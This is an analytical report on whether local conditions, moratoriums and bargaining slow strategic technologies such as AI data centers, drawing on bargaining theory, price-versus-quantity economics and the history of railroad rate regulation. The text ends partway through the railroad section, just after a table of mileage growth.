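# Can conditions and public bargaining slow a strategic technology without stopping it?

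## What it means to slow a technology without stopping it

Governments usually let a new technology grow under conditions rather than leaving it alone or forbidding it. In the 1870s several American states capped what railroads could charge, and the railroads kept laying track. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but continued testing underground. Cambridge, Massachusetts, let genetic engineering research go ahead in the 1970s under rules that a panel of residents had helped to write. American towns and states now argue over data centers, the warehouses of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). It is hard to establish whether such conditions slow a technology or only change where and how it grows and who bears the burden, especially when a government believes it cannot do without the technology.

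The data center dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether opposition has slowed a technology. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a group that tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, which suggests that opposition is working. An article published by Tom's Hardware in October, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, suggests that it has had little effect. The article relayed an audit by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of the industry. Of about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity (measured by the electricity sites can draw) in areas with a pause on building, the audit found only 2.3 likely to run late, compared with 38 due to come online in 2027. The audit left out a permit freeze in Texas.

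Both counts can be right because they measure different things. Data Center Watch adds up the value of every project that ran into trouble with opponents, however briefly. SemiAnalysis looks only at places with a formal pause and estimates how much capacity will arrive late. The opponents' aims do not settle which count matters, since the stated purpose of AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), written for local campaigners, is "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centers. A town that wins a noise limit and a yearly fee while the building goes up has restricted the project but not stopped it, and may not have slowed it.

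### Terms

*Conditional expansion* is growth that an authority allows only if the developer, or someone else, meets stated terms. For example, a utility might first have to build a power line, or a government might first have to find a place for the waste. Conditional expansion need not slow growth. One contributor to Fortune (2026) proposes a "Capacity Expansion Bargain" meant to keep the data center buildout moving. Companies would pay the costs their projects create, bring new power onto the grid and publish operating data. In return, governments would move compliant projects through permitting on a clear timetable.

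*Public bargaining* is negotiation over a technology's terms in which legislatures, regulators, courts, voters or towns have the power to refuse or delay. In consultation, by contrast, officials hear objections and may then ignore them. *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, by a group of Wyoming economists in Issues in Science and Technology, describes residents asking what they will get in return for a project and who will pay for costs that appear after it opens. How much a town can get depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* describes a weak bargaining position, in which the town can either negotiate the best deal available or watch the developer build next door and suffer some of the effects anyway.

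A *strategic technology* is one that a government thinks it must have for security or economic strength, usually because rivals are building it too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on AI treaties, explains that a government that restrains its own industry may lose the lead to a foreign program. Restraint by both governments can leave both better off, but only while each would still have time to respond if the other secretly went ahead. A town that refuses a strategic technology may therefore face opposition from its own national government as well as the developer. An industry article, Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, predicts that companies will build the capacity regardless, because national competitiveness depends on it, and that the public fight will decide which places get it and under what rules.

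A *moratorium* is a pause on approvals for a fixed or renewable period, in law or in practice. By October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed moratoriums on data centers or banned them, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The usual justification is that officials need time to study a project's effects and write rules. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that companies must still answer for what they build, and that a pause alone cannot ensure they do.

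*Displacement* occurs when an activity blocked in one place or form reappears in another. Professor Aldrich says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that data center developers who meet organized resistance move elsewhere and keep building, as developers of other unpopular facilities have done. This is plausible, but a move does not prove displacement. CoStar, a property news and data company, finds developers gathering in places with political support and predictable rules. It also finds them going to rural Idaho, Louisiana and Texas for much cheaper land, and cheap land would attract them even without protests.

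A condition differs from a ban because the developer can satisfy it. But a town may write a condition that no developer could meet, which would have the same effect as a ban. Where law or politics rules out a ban, AI Now Institute advises local governments to require special permits instead, so that they can reject any data center that doesn't comply with their plans for water, energy, heat or public health.

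A condition is easier to enforce than a voluntary pledge. An authority can withhold a permit until the developer builds a required water main, but if the company has only promised the main, the town can do little more than complain. A *community benefits agreement* is a contract in which a developer promises a host community money, services or limits in return for approval or support. It falls between a condition and a pledge, because the community can sue to enforce it but must find the means to do so. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the evidence for such agreements is mixed, especially in smaller towns, and that the promised money can stop if the company goes bankrupt or sells the site.

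Some conditions are *price conditions*, which make the developer pay through a fee, a tax or the cost of grid upgrades. Others are *quantity or time conditions*, which limit how much anyone may build or how soon. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, make the same distinction from the developer's side. A company can fund the grid upgrade, redesign the cooling or negotiate the community agreement and then continue building, but it can only wait if a state has stopped issuing permits.

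### Four outcomes

When people say that a protest "slowed" a technology, they may mean one of four things. A *delay* postpones growth by a fixed time, after which it resumes at its old pace. A *lower growth rate* makes the technology fall further behind its old path every year. A *ceiling* stops growth at some level but doesn't slow it before then. The fourth is a change in form, place or cost that leaves the pace the same, as when a power plant gets a better filter or a company builds a factory in the next county instead.

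A simple calculation shows how much these differ. Suppose capacity starts at 100 and doubles every year. This rate is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The pause in the table falls in the first six months. In the local case, a tenth of all building sites stay closed for three years and developers build four-fifths of the refused capacity elsewhere, so total capacity grows by 98 percent a year instead of 100.

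| Scenario | After one year | After three years | Time behind the unlimited path at year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 800 | none |
| Six-month pause everywhere, no catch-up | 141 | 566 | 6 months |
| Growth cut to 50 percent a year | 150 | 338 | about 15 months |
| Ceiling at 400 | 200 | 400 | 12 months |
| Pause on a tenth of sites, most building moves | 198 | 776 | about 16 days |

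After one year the pause looks like the harshest measure in the table, ahead of halving annual growth. By the third year that order has permanently reversed. A paused industry stays six months behind, while one growing at 50 percent a year falls another five months behind every year. The ceiling has no effect for two years, then adds a full year of delay every year. Anyone who judges a settlement soon after the signing will tend to overrate pauses and overlook the effect of ceilings.

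The result in the last row depends almost entirely on how much of the refused building moves elsewhere. If none of it moved, capacity would reach 686 and the delay would be nearly three months. If four-fifths moved, the delay would be about two weeks. If the local pause lasted only six months and the same share moved, capacity would reach 795, about three days behind. The paused places would still have got what they wanted, with no new building inside their borders, but the change for the country as a whole would be too small to measure.

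"Without catch-up" is also a large assumption, because developers who spend a pause ordering equipment and raising money may build faster afterward and reach 800 on time. The same uncertainty applies to proposals to pause AI training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that stopped and restarted could go straight to the size of training run it would otherwise have reached, or would have to scale up step by step. It seeks to settle the question with a historical case in which a technology grew steadily until an outside event paused it, but doubts that a good one exists.

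Slowing the growth of one quantity can matter more than it sounds if other things depend on that quantity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. The result is a theoretical forecast supported by evidence from two families of models, not an observation of an actual slowdown.

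### The counterfactual problem

The claim that a protest slowed a technology depends on what would have happened without the protest, which nobody observes. Recessions, falling demand and shortages of parts also slow growth. In the earlier example, the industry's growth fell to 50 percent a year and its capacity ended at 338. If a recession would have cut growth to 60 percent anyway, capacity would have reached only about 410 without the protest. The new terms would then account for 72 of the shortfall, and the recession for the other 390.

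Some technologies slow down as they grow, even without opposition or a recession. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On current trends, a trillion-dollar cluster of AI computers would appear around 2030, but longer lead times would push it to about 2035. Campaigners who began in 2027 could easily take credit for part of that five-year delay, even though lead times caused it.

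Counts of cancelled projects can also mislead. *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), published in Reason, a magazine hostile to the protests, points out that cancellations have risen partly because proposals have. The proposals may also be speculative. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by April the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new load, on a grid whose record demand is about 85. Developers will never build most of that. Opponents who defeat a project that had no financing and no equipment on order have not slowed growth.

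Delays also have mixed causes. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 might be late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* attributes these potential delays to a combination of power supply, permits and opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute the estimate because they say it relies on speculative announcements. Their own forecast for sites that large technology companies build themselves had changed by about 1 percent in six months. Delays were already common before the protests peaked. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

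The causes of delay are sometimes easier to identify in a single project than in totals. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a New Jersey developer took ten or eleven months to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a site, instead of the four it had promised, because suppliers delivered late and installation was slow. They do not mention protest. In their New Mexico case, the causes are harder to separate. State regulators doubted that the gas turbines planned for an Oracle campus would stay under a pollution threshold, and in March 2026 the state land office refused a route for the gas pipeline. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells with far lower emissions, but these needed the same pipeline. Federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline in May, and SemiAnalysis moved its date for first power from 2027 to 2029. The project was both changed and delayed. Organized opponents slowed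 every step, but no one can say how much of the delay they caused.

Developers' own explanations are limited evidence of why a project was dropped. One developer blamed zoning changes when it dropped a 250-megawatt project, but Fortune (2026) notes that petitions and protests had come first. The council may have changed the rules in response to the protests, or it may have changed them anyway.

Comparing a place that imposed terms with a neighbor that did not overstates the slowdown when projects move from one to the other. Suppose two counties would each have built 10 units. One imposes a pause, and 8 of its units move to the other. The paused county now builds none and its neighbor builds 18, so the comparison suggests a loss of 18 units, when the two counties together lost only 2.

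Continued growth after a settlement can also be misread. Growth might have been faster without the settlement, or the terms may have restricted something that was not holding growth back. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027 and suggests that the shortage could move from buildings to chips. If chips run short, a county that delays a building will barely slow the industry, because the building would have stood partly empty. The same delay would slow the industry more in a year when chips were plentiful.

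### Reading a case

Cases as different as a railroad law and an AI treaty can be compared on four facts: who could refuse, what they asked for, what the other side conceded, and what happened to growth afterward. A body has real power to refuse if a project needs its approval, while protesters have that power only if they can sway such a body. Demands and concessions need separate entries because campaigners often ask for a halt and settle for a fee, and developers sometimes concede what they had already planned to do. For example, Barkin and colleagues expected data center companies to end up paying for the infrastructure they need regardless of who won the November elections, so such payments are weak evidence of bargaining power.

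Lowell, Massachusetts, had answered only some of these questions by early 2026. According to Route Fifty's *Shifting politics around data centers scramble Healey AI push* (2026), the city council had the power to refuse and used it to pass a moratorium. One member who voted for it said she was torn between the neighbors and the union. The council had not yet decided what to ask for, and planned to use the time to consider new zoning and perhaps a compulsory community benefits agreement. Until it set those terms, the developer had nothing to concede. Even a complete halt in Lowell would not answer the last question, whether growth had slowed, because that also depends on what the same companies built in other towns over several years, compared with what they would have built anyway.

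## What bargaining theory and economic models predict

The terms a city council like Lowell's can demand depend on each side's *outside option*, the best result that side can get without a deal. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this and shows why even a generous bargain may leave the technology growing as fast as before.

### A bargain over one site

Suppose a project is worth $100 million to its developer in one town and $85 million at the next best site, where nobody would demand payment. The project would cost the first town $10 million in noise, strained water supplies and other harm. The town should turn down any payment below $10 million, because it would do better without the project. The developer should refuse to pay more than $15 million, because beyond that it would earn more by moving. Any payment between $10 million and $15 million leaves both sides better off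 than no deal, and a payment of $12.5 million would split the gains evenly.

The developer builds the same project on the same date at every price in that range. If the talks fail, it builds at the second site and earns $15 million less. The town has real power, since it can win a payment or keep the project out, but neither result does much to slow the technology.

A *veto point* is a body or procedure that can block or delay a project. In many towns, it can only delay. Suppose a town can hold the developer up for six months, and each month costs the developer $2 million. Waiting would cost the developer $12 million, less than the $15 million it would lose by moving, so it will pay at most $12 million for a quick start. Because the project will arrive whatever the town does, the town will suffer $10 million of harm even without a deal, so it gains from accepting almost any payment. An even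 split would give it about $6 million, which doesn't cover the harm. If the town could delay the project for more than seven and a half months, the developer would rather leave than wait, and the town would have as much bargaining power as if it could refuse the project.

The developer's strongest bargaining advantage is that it can build at the second site. If that town also insists on $10 million to cover its own harm, the developer would earn only $75 million there, and the first town can ask for up to $25 million. If every possible site sets the same terms, the developer can't avoid them by moving, and it will pay up to $100 million rather than give up the project.

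| What the host can do | Least the host accepts | Most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, while the next site asks for nothing | $10 million | $15 million |
| Refuse, while the next site asks for $10 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Refuse, while every site sets the same terms | $10 million | $100 million |
| Only delay, for six months | almost nothing | $12 million |

Towns that agree on common terms have an incentive to undercut each other. If all the towns have agreed to ask for $40 million and the developer prefers the first town, the second gets nothing. The second town could win the project by asking for $20 million. The developer would then keep $65 million instead of $60 million, and the second town would be $10 million ahead after accounting for the harm it bears. The first town would then have to cut its price as well. A state or national law that sets a minimum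 for every town removes this incentive.

Real bargainers also don't know how much a deal is worth to each other. The developer has a reason to exaggerate how good its other site is, and the town has a reason to exaggerate the harm. Either side may hold out too long and lose a deal that would have helped both. Residents' interests differ too, because the neighbors bear most of the noise, while the payment may go into a budget that serves everyone.

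### When an offer of money backfires

The model assumes that a payment of $10 million makes up for $10 million of harm. The best-known reason to doubt this is a Swiss study that the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*. They surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that the authorities were considering as a site for a nuclear waste repository. Interviewers first asked people whether they would accept the repository, then asked them whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum.

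Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the study, reports that acceptance among 305 residents fell from 50.8 percent without payment to 24.6 percent with it, so about 80 people switched from yes to no. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The size of the payment, up to about $8,700 a person, made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall as *crowding out*. Many residents had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, because the country had to put it somewhere. The offer of money made the request seem like a sale instead of a duty, so people could consider whether they wanted to sell.

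Residents may have refused for other reasons. They may have taken the payment as a sign of danger, reasoning that nobody offers thousands of dollars a year for something harmless, or they may have been holding out for a better offer. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked for both. Few respondents said they saw a link between the payment and the risk, and almost nobody who had refused changed their answer when interviewers raised the offer. These checks help, but they rely on what people said about their own reasons.

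The checks do not remove two weaknesses in the design. The same people answered both questions in a row, so someone who had just agreed without payment may have taken the second question as an attempt to buy them. Asking separate groups would have avoided this. The money was also imaginary, so people gave up nothing by refusing it and could look principled in front of the interviewer. Residents voting on a real payment might have answered differently.

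*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, surveyed fifty experiments on how payment affects public-spirited behavior. Payment often weakened people's social motives, but less commonly it strengthened them.

In the bargaining model, crowding out raises the minimum the town will accept. If a cash offer pushes that minimum from $10 million to $16 million, no deal is possible, even though the developer was ready to cover all the harm. How often this happens outside Switzerland probably depends on how strong residents' sense of duty was before the offer. Residents may feel some obligation to store their country's waste but none to live beside a private company's building, so money would have less to crowd out in the second case.

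### Fees and caps

We can learn little about a whole industry from one site, so suppose developers are considering ten projects, worth $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $100 million. If the government charges a fee of $5 million per project, every project is still profitable and developers build all ten. The fee transfers $50 million to the government without slowing development. If the fee were $32 million, the three least valuable projects would lose money, and developers would build the other seven.

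A price condition therefore slows a technology only by making some projects unprofitable. It can speed up growth if the payment leads a town to accept a project it would otherwise have refused, or if the money funds a power line that later projects need.

The government could also have issued seven permits. If developers can trade the permits, the seven most valuable projects go ahead, as they do with the fee. The two policies have different results when the government has misjudged what the projects are worth. In the next table, the fee stays at $32 million and the cap at seven, and developers would build all ten projects if there were neither a fee nor a cap.

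| What the projects turn out to be worth | Built with the fee | Built with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 7 | 7 |
| Twice as much | 9 | 7 |
| Half as much | 4 | 7 |

In a boom, the fee stops one project and the cap stops three. Governments are most likely to be bargaining over a strategic technology during a boom, so fees that look heavy when officials set them may soon restrain little. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, makes the general point about climate policy: a tax fixes the cost of each further step of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota does the reverse.

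The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each kind of mistake matters more. His planner wants to control something such as air pollution but doesn't know exactly what it will cost firms to clean up. With full knowledge, a price and a quantity limit achieve the same result. Without it, the expected advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ 2(C″)²

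Here σ² measures the uncertainty in the planner's estimate of marginal cost, the cost of one further step. C″ is how steeply that cost rises with each step. B″, a negative number, is how steeply the benefit of each further step falls. If σ² is 4, C″ is 2 and B″ is −1, then Δ is 0.5 and the price does better. If B″ is −5 instead, Δ is −1.5 and the quantity limit does better.

A quantity limit works better than a price where a small overshoot does great damage. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A cap is also better than a fee for a power grid that would fail above a certain load. A fee may do as well or better for noise or traffic that grows by the same amount with each new building, because there is no such threshold. Weitzman also found that the case for a price is stronger when there are many producers with different costs, because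 those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting.

His result leaves out politics, though he notes in passing that if an agency sets the price and a legislature sets the quantity, the price will be more flexible but there is more danger of the agency "caving in to special interest groups." His model also requires the planner to assign probabilities to costs and benefits. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that we know too little about climate change to justify any such probabilities, and reworks the comparison without them. A government may know even less about the harms of a new technology.

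A time condition, such as a moratorium, works like a cap of zero for as long as it lasts. Like any cap, it slows the whole industry only if developers cannot build in a neighboring jurisdiction instead.

### A rival abroad

For a strategic technology, the neighbor may be another country. Unlike towns, national governments then have to satisfy people at home who want limits while dealing with a foreign government that may gain from those limits.

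Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. At the first level, a government's negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts. At the second, voters, legislators, agencies and interest groups at home decide whether to accept the result. Putnam calls the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's *win-set*. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

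A small win-set can help a negotiator, but one that is too small can prevent a deal. During talks over the Panama Canal, American negotiators warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, which gave the Americans a reason to concede less. In the one-town model, if the mayor can show that the council will reject anything below $13 million, the range shrinks from $10–15 million to $13–15 million, and the town gets more. If the council will reject anything below $16 million, the range is empty and the developer leaves. Putnam credits the economist Thomas Schelling with recognizing both the leverage and the risk of breakdown.

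Putnam was writing about governments that want an agreement with each other, so his framework needs an extra step before it applies to a government deciding whether to restrain its own industry. Suppose that limits on a technology would spare a country $30 billion of harm and cost it $20 billion in lost output. Counting only these domestic effects, the limits would leave the country $10 billion better off. But if a rival country carries on without limits, the first country also loses $25 billion in markets and security, which leaves it $15 billion worse off. A treaty that binds the rival to the same limits would prevent the $25 billion loss. If the rival is so far behind that its gains would cost the first country only $5 billion, the limits are worth having even without a treaty.

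Rivalry therefore gives a national government a reason to weaken limits that its own citizens want. The most direct method is *pre-emption*, in which a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate. In the one-town model, a town that loses its power to refuse or delay has nothing to bargain with, so it bears the $10 million of harm without payment. But rivalry also makes delay more expensive for the developer, which helps a town that keeps its powers. If each month of delay costs $5 million instead of $2 million, a six-month delay costs the developer $30 million, and the town can ask for as much as if it could refuse outright. Greater urgency makes a local veto more valuable and gives the national government a stronger reason to remove it.

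Foreign pressure can also support limits. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of national output, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States to end controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted at home. The summit gave these officials a reason that their opponents found harder to dismiss, and the governments kept nearly all their promises. Officials who want to restrain a technology could use a treaty in the same way.

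Such a treaty could fail even if nobody meant to cheat. Putnam uses the term *involuntary defection* for when a government cannot keep its word because its legislature or public refuses, as distinct from when it breaks its word for gain. In 1978 the other governments worried less about President Carter's sincerity on oil prices than about his ability to get the policy past his opponents. A rival considering limits on its own industry would have the same worry about a partner with powerful companies and a divided legislature.

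### When it pays to wait

So far slower growth has appeared only as a loss to developers and governments. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when a society would, for its own good, choose to adopt a technology slowly. They have AI in mind, but their model covers any technology that raises growth across the economy and might turn out to be dangerous.

In one economic model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which people find many harmful uses for it. If that happens, a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

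A sector should switch when what it gains now exceeds what it can expect to lose later. If the new technology is equally well suited to every sector, this means switching when

New − Old > p × λ × η × [Old ÷ (r − g) + (d − 1) × New ÷ (r − h)]

New and Old are what the sector would produce with each technology. The current probability that a disaster lies ahead is p, the yearly rate at which it would arrive is λ, and the chance that the sector could not switch back is η. The damage is d times what the sector produces with the new technology. The discount rate is r, and g and h are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The bracket is the total loss to a sector that could not switch back, which is the old technology's future output plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces.

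Waiting helps because the gain on the left grows as the new technology pulls ahead, and p falls as years pass without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start p at 20 percent and set λ at 5 percent a year, so that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under their rule for updating beliefs, p falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these numbers, the formula implies that the safest sector should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43.

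If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should be slower, taking almost 60 years to complete. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse, and because so much of the benefit lies in the distant future, a few years' delay gives up little by comparison. The safest sectors start earlier in this case, after about nine years, and the extra caution applies to the dangerous ones. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

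In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left alone adopt too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each one. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If social media companies lose little from disinformation that does society great harm, they will be among the first to adopt at any common tax rate. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can always improve on no regulation by barring the most harmful uses until a set date and leaving the rest alone. In this report's terms, a time condition on dangerous uses can change the order of adoption, which a uniform price condition cannot do.

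The case for waiting depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If every sector could switch back, η and the right-hand side of the formula would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people can discover harm only through use, society learns nothing by waiting, and a few early trials where mistakes can be undone make more sense than a general delay. They leave such experiments to later work, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

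They admit that nobody knows the true values of their inputs, so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. The model also includes only one country. A government that waits 40 years while a rival does not may fall behind and suffer the disaster anyway, since disinformation and cyberattacks cross borders.

### Whether limits can last

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine whether AI that can replace most human labor would push world economic growth above 30 percent a year. They put the chance of both widespread automation and such growth by the end of the century at about even. One objection they consider is that governments could prevent this through regulation. Setting aside what governments should do, they conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is "unlikely" to block them.

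Erdil and Besiroglu give two main reasons why limits on AI would be hard to maintain. First, the financial and military rewards for letting AI spread would be enormous, so governments would be tempted to relax their own limits and would doubt that others were keeping theirs. Second, limits would become harder to enforce. Governments can monitor large computing sites today, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates, one that the computing needed halves every 16 months and another that it halves every 9. At those rates, developers could match a training run that a limit blocks today with between a fifth and a sixteenth of the computing three years later. To prevent that, a government would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller sites.

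For this reason they expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power plants. Their historical evidence is weaker. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop other countries from catching up by banning the export of industrial machinery and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints, workers left, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But England was not trying to restrain its own mills. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a government can slow a technology at home, though it shows how hard it is to keep one from spreading abroad.

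By Erdil and Besiroglu's standard, regulation would block explosive growth only if it held growth near its historical pace for several decades. Conditions could cut the growth of AI by a third, or delay it by five years, and still count as a failure. But they don't rule out success. They write that the need for huge amounts of computing makes regulation easier than it looked a decade earlier, and that a visible disaster might frighten governments into acting.

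Later work changes the argument in two places. If *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is right that AI progress slows in step with computing, better software would not make up for a lasting restriction on computing. But the forecast does not cover whether governments would keep the restriction in place. Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives a reason to value delay even if everyone adopts the technology in the end, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu treat mere delay as the lesser outcome. Delay can be worthwhile when harm is irreversible and people learn about it over time.

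### Four predictions

The models lead to four predictions, which the history of other technologies can test.

The bargaining model predicts that people who want terms from a developer will win them if they can credibly refuse the project, either because it needs their approval or because they can delay it so long that the developer would rather leave. If they can delay it only briefly, they should get terms worth less than the harm the project does them. The model would be wrong about where bargaining power comes from if protesters who could neither block a project nor influence anyone who could repeatedly won expensive terms.

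Bargains are likely to be more common where the developer can meet the terms and still make a profit. Impossible terms are likely to lead the developer to sue, evade them or leave. But terms that are easy to meet would probably mostly change a technology's cost or design, so the settlements both sides accept most readily would probably also slow it least. The exceptions would be caps, pauses and charges high enough to make some projects unprofitable.

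Bargaining theory predicts tougher terms and less displacement where the developer has few alternative sites. Sites may be few because the technology needs a particular place, or because a higher government has set the same rules everywhere. If developers who seemed to have many good alternatives stayed and paid heavily anyway, either the alternatives were worse than they looked or something other than money kept them.

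National governments are likely to keep limits that hold back a strategic technology only when an agreement also binds their rivals or when those rivals are far behind. If a rival is close and unrestrained, governments are likely to weaken the limits, exempt the uses they care about most, or take away towns' and states' power to refuse. It would be strong evidence against this prediction if a government held back for years while such a rival advanced quickly, provided that the government regarded the technology as essential.

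## Rate regulation of American railroads, 1870–1916

American railroads offer an early test of these predictions. Between 1870 and 1916, first the states and then Congress limited what railroads could charge, while the network grew from about 53,000 miles to 254,000. A rate limit works much like a price condition, even though it is not a fee, because it stops only the lines it makes unprofitable.

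### Why governments wanted railroads and shippers wanted limits

The United States had military and commercial reasons to want railroads. After it took California from Mexico and settlers found gold there, people could reach the new state from the East only by a long and dangerous journey by wagon or sail. Governments gave private companies land to encourage them to build. The land was worth little, but its price would rise sharply once trains connected it to a market. According to Cain's *Transportation*, an essay on the historical statistics, the federal government gave away 131 million acres and the states another 49 million, together more than the area of Texas.

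The railroads also let the army control territory that the United States had previously only claimed. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's 2026 article comparing railroads with data centers, describes how railroads helped the government kill, subdue and remove Native Americans. Native nations resisted, but they had no vote in the legislatures that regulated the railroads, and the rate laws did not help them.

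No foreign rival was close to overtaking the American network. By 1860 it was already longer than those of Britain, France and the German states combined. The railroad case therefore provides no evidence about whether a government will keep its limits on a strategic technology when a rival is catching up.

Farmers and merchants generally wanted railroads but objected to how they charged. Several lines competed for freight between large cities, while many small towns had only one, which could charge what it liked. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. The dispute over those rates reached the Supreme Court in 1886. Railroads also gave favored shippers rebates, secret refunds that let them undersell competitors who paid the full rate.

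### The Granger laws

In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to limit railroad rates. People called them *Granger laws* after the Grange, a farmers' organization, but Atkinson's *Popular Sovereignty and Railroad Regulation* describes how merchants, townspeople, passengers and lawyers joined the farmers in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Historical Society records that the Grangers allied with Democrats and the liquor interests in 1873 and elected a farmer as governor. The next year the legislature passed the Potter Law, which sorted railroads and freight into classes and fixed maximum rates. This fits the first prediction, since the protesters won terms by taking over a body that could impose them.

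A railroad could not move its track to another state, so legislatures had a strong bargaining position over existing lines. The companies' main threat was to stop building new ones. Alexander Mitchell, president of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul, told the governor that the Potter Law would cut his freight rates by about 25 percent and had destroyed all future railroad enterprise.

Wisconsin repealed its railroad rate law in 1876. In *Railroad Transportation* (1885), the economist Arthur Hadley attributed the repeal to the law's economic effects. He wrote that by its second year no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend and construction had stopped, so the legislators who had passed the law hurried to undo it. William Larrabee, a former governor of Iowa, disputed this in 1893. He claimed that the railroads had never properly obeyed the Granger laws, and that legislators replaced the laws with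 permanent commissions because they expected commissions to work better.

Railroads lost the freedom to set their maximum rates while the laws lasted, and those in Wisconsin regained much of it when the state's law was repealed. But state regulation continued to spread. By 1885, 24 states and the Dakota Territory had railroad commissions, according to Scribner's *Slow Train Coming* (2013). Some, mostly in the Northeast, could only report violations and recommend action, while many in the Midwest and South could issue orders on rates.

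### The laws or the panic

Hadley's account became the standard one, but the financial panic of 1873 was a rival explanation. The investment bank Jay Cooke and Co. failed that September after buying heavily into railroad bonds, and the panic followed. By 1875, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Ulysses S. Grant (1869-1877)*, 24 percent of American railroads had declared bankruptcy.

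In *The Effects of the Granger Acts*, Detrick (1903) tried to separate the two causes by comparing the Granger states with Indiana, Michigan, Missouri and Nebraska, four neighbors with roughly similar conditions but no such laws. His figures came originally from the railroads, so he thought any bias would exaggerate the damage.

| Growth in railroad mileage (percent) | 1871–73 | 1874–75, Granger laws in force | 1876–77 |
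|---|---|---|---|
| Four Granger states | 44.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Wisconsin alone | 55 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Four neighboring states | 45.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Ten southern states | 16.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| United States | 33 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

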